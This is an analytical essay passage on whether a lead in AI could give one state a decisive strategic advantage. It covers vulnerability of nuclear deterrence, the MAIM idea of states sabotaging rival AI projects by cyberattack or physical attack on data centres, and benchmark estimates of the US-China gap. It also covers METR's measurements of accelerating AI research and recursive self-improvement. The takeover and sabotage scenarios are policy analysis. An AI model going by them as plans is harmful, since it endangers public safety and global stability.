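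Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow that very fast AI progress could open a window in which a nuclear arsenal is vulnerable. In their view, this depends mainly on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage much faster than threatened states adapt. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors or sensors, but might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected. Even then, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect testing, military planning and political hesitation to slow the leader down, by an amount nobody can know in advance.

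Pimpale's two to five years would give a rival time to respond. If the rival obtained equally good AI seven months after the leader and started work on countermeasures only then, it would still have 17 to 53 months before the leader was ready. Pimpale expects the leader to improve its weapons faster than the rival can adapt, which is plausible only if the lead in AI lasts or grows. He also says that revealing the new weapons might get the leader a surrender without a war but would give the rival more time to respond. Hiding them would gain the leader time, but it would have to use the weapons to benefit from them.

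His case is strongest on cost, because AI could plausibly make weapons much cheaper for one side. It is weaker on whether the leader could be certain of success, because even with cheaper interceptors and satellites, the leader wouldn't know how many submarines it had missed. If progress is gradual and the lead is a year or two, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument. If AI produced decades' worth of advances in military technology in months, the way states adapted in the past would be a poor guide.

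### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished if it seemed likely to give that rival a "strategic monopoly", power great enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. They could start with covert cyberattacks on the training of a new model and, if those failed, attack data centres physically. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and consider it the default. Protecting data centres against such attacks would be slow and expensive.

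If they are right, a lead has to survive sabotage as well as copying. Because current leads are short, sabotage wouldn't have to do much damage. A project seven months ahead would lose its lead if an attack set it back by eight months and its rival kept working. But the leader could sabotage its rival in return, and both might then fall behind a third state.

The main objection is that rivals may not know when to act. The Modern War Institute's article points out that the first superintelligence would leave no trace like the radioactivity that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. It predicts that decisive leads in hiding or finding nuclear weapons would be short and hard to recognise at the time. A government could attack a harmless project by mistake or miss the dangerous one.

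Judging AI progress is difficult even from inside a company. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the American company. According to METR, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published study, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government would have to rely on the published evidence and its spies.

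Pimpale also objects that sabotage works only early on. Once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable model, destroying a data centre doesn't destroy every copy of it. Physical attacks on data centres or researchers would also probably start a war. The rival therefore has to act while the danger is still uncertain, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify. The United States had the same problem with the Soviet bomb and did not attack.

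These objections make sabotage less reliable but do not rule it out. A nuclear-armed state that believed it was about to lose its deterrent might take great risks on poor evidence. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that states can interfere with a project if they see early on that it will lead to a decisive advantage. They would see this much more easily if the leader announced its intention to dominate.

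### The gap between the United States and China

Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Even at its widest, it was less than a third as long as the American lead in atomic bombs.

Other measures suggest a smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues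 the downward trend in Bloomberg's estimates.

In a newer report, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models might instead fall up to nine months behind. He cited American export controls, China's less mature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

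The same lead can be 3% when measured by test scores and seven months when measured by time. Scores on many tests can't exceed 100%, so the difference between two good models shrinks as both near the maximum, even if one remains months behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. In an online discussion called *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one participant suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this, but added that a less charitable reader might distrust tests that only the American government can run.

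A lead is also hard to measure in months, because companies release models at irregular intervals and a rival's model rarely gets exactly the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis from August 2026, explains that comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it makes the gap look too long or too short. The analysis favors fitting a smooth line to each country's scores and comparing the lines.

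The estimated length of a lead depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponded to eight points on its index. At the longer-run pace of 14 points a year it measured from September 2024, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months. Either progress had recently sped up or the timing of releases made the lag look shorter.

American spending has not so far produced a lead of several years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and had nearly twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024, $109 billion against $9.3 billion. It cites the narrow gap in test results between the two countries' models as evidence against a durable lead. But computing power might matter more once AI does much of the research, because more chips would then mean more AI researchers.

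### What the pace of progress implies

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The best public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours at least half the time. At that doubling rate, a state with a seven-month lead could complete tasks almost four times as long as its rival could, and a four-year lead would make them about 10,000 times as long.

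If military strength also doubled every 3.6 months, a leader with a sixteenth of the force it needed would reach the full amount in a little over 14 months, plus any production time. The ability to complete longer software tasks may not add nearly that much military strength. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI did worse on work that needs judgment. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that the AI designed useful. Weapons development includes many problems with checkable answers, but deciding whether a disarming strike would work is mostly a matter of judgment.

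METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

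The effect of this on a lead depends on whether rivals speed up too. If the leader advances *k* times as fast as the follower, its lead grows by *k* − 1 months every month. The table starts from a seven-month lead and uses METR's range.

| Speed-up (*k*) | Lead after a year if only the leader speeds up | Lead if both speed up at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 11 months | 5 months |
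| 2 times | 19 months | 3.5 months |
| 3 times | 31 months | 2.3 months |

If each side instead speeds up when its own AI becomes good enough, the lead stays at seven months, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars. If only the leader doubled its speed, its lead would grow from seven months to two years in 17 months. The leader would then have to stop its rivals from using similar AI for their own research, which is difficult when open-weight models are only about four months behind.

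Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research by the end of 2027. It predicts rapid progress, mostly in software, and a greater risk that one government or company gains a decisive strategic advantage. The leader might have far better AI than its rivals, but the rest of the world would look much as it does now. Because the leader would start with today's factories and weapons, it would depend heavily on cyberattacks or on how quickly it could build more factories and weapons.

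Military technology would have to advance 34 to 51 times faster than normal for America's present seven-month lead in AI to equal Aschenbrenner's 20 to 30 years of military progress. METR has measured a doubling in the pace of AI development at one company, but nobody has measured a speed-up in weapons development close to 34-fold. The American lead would therefore be decisive only if AI progress became much faster and, as a result, weapons took much less time to build and test.
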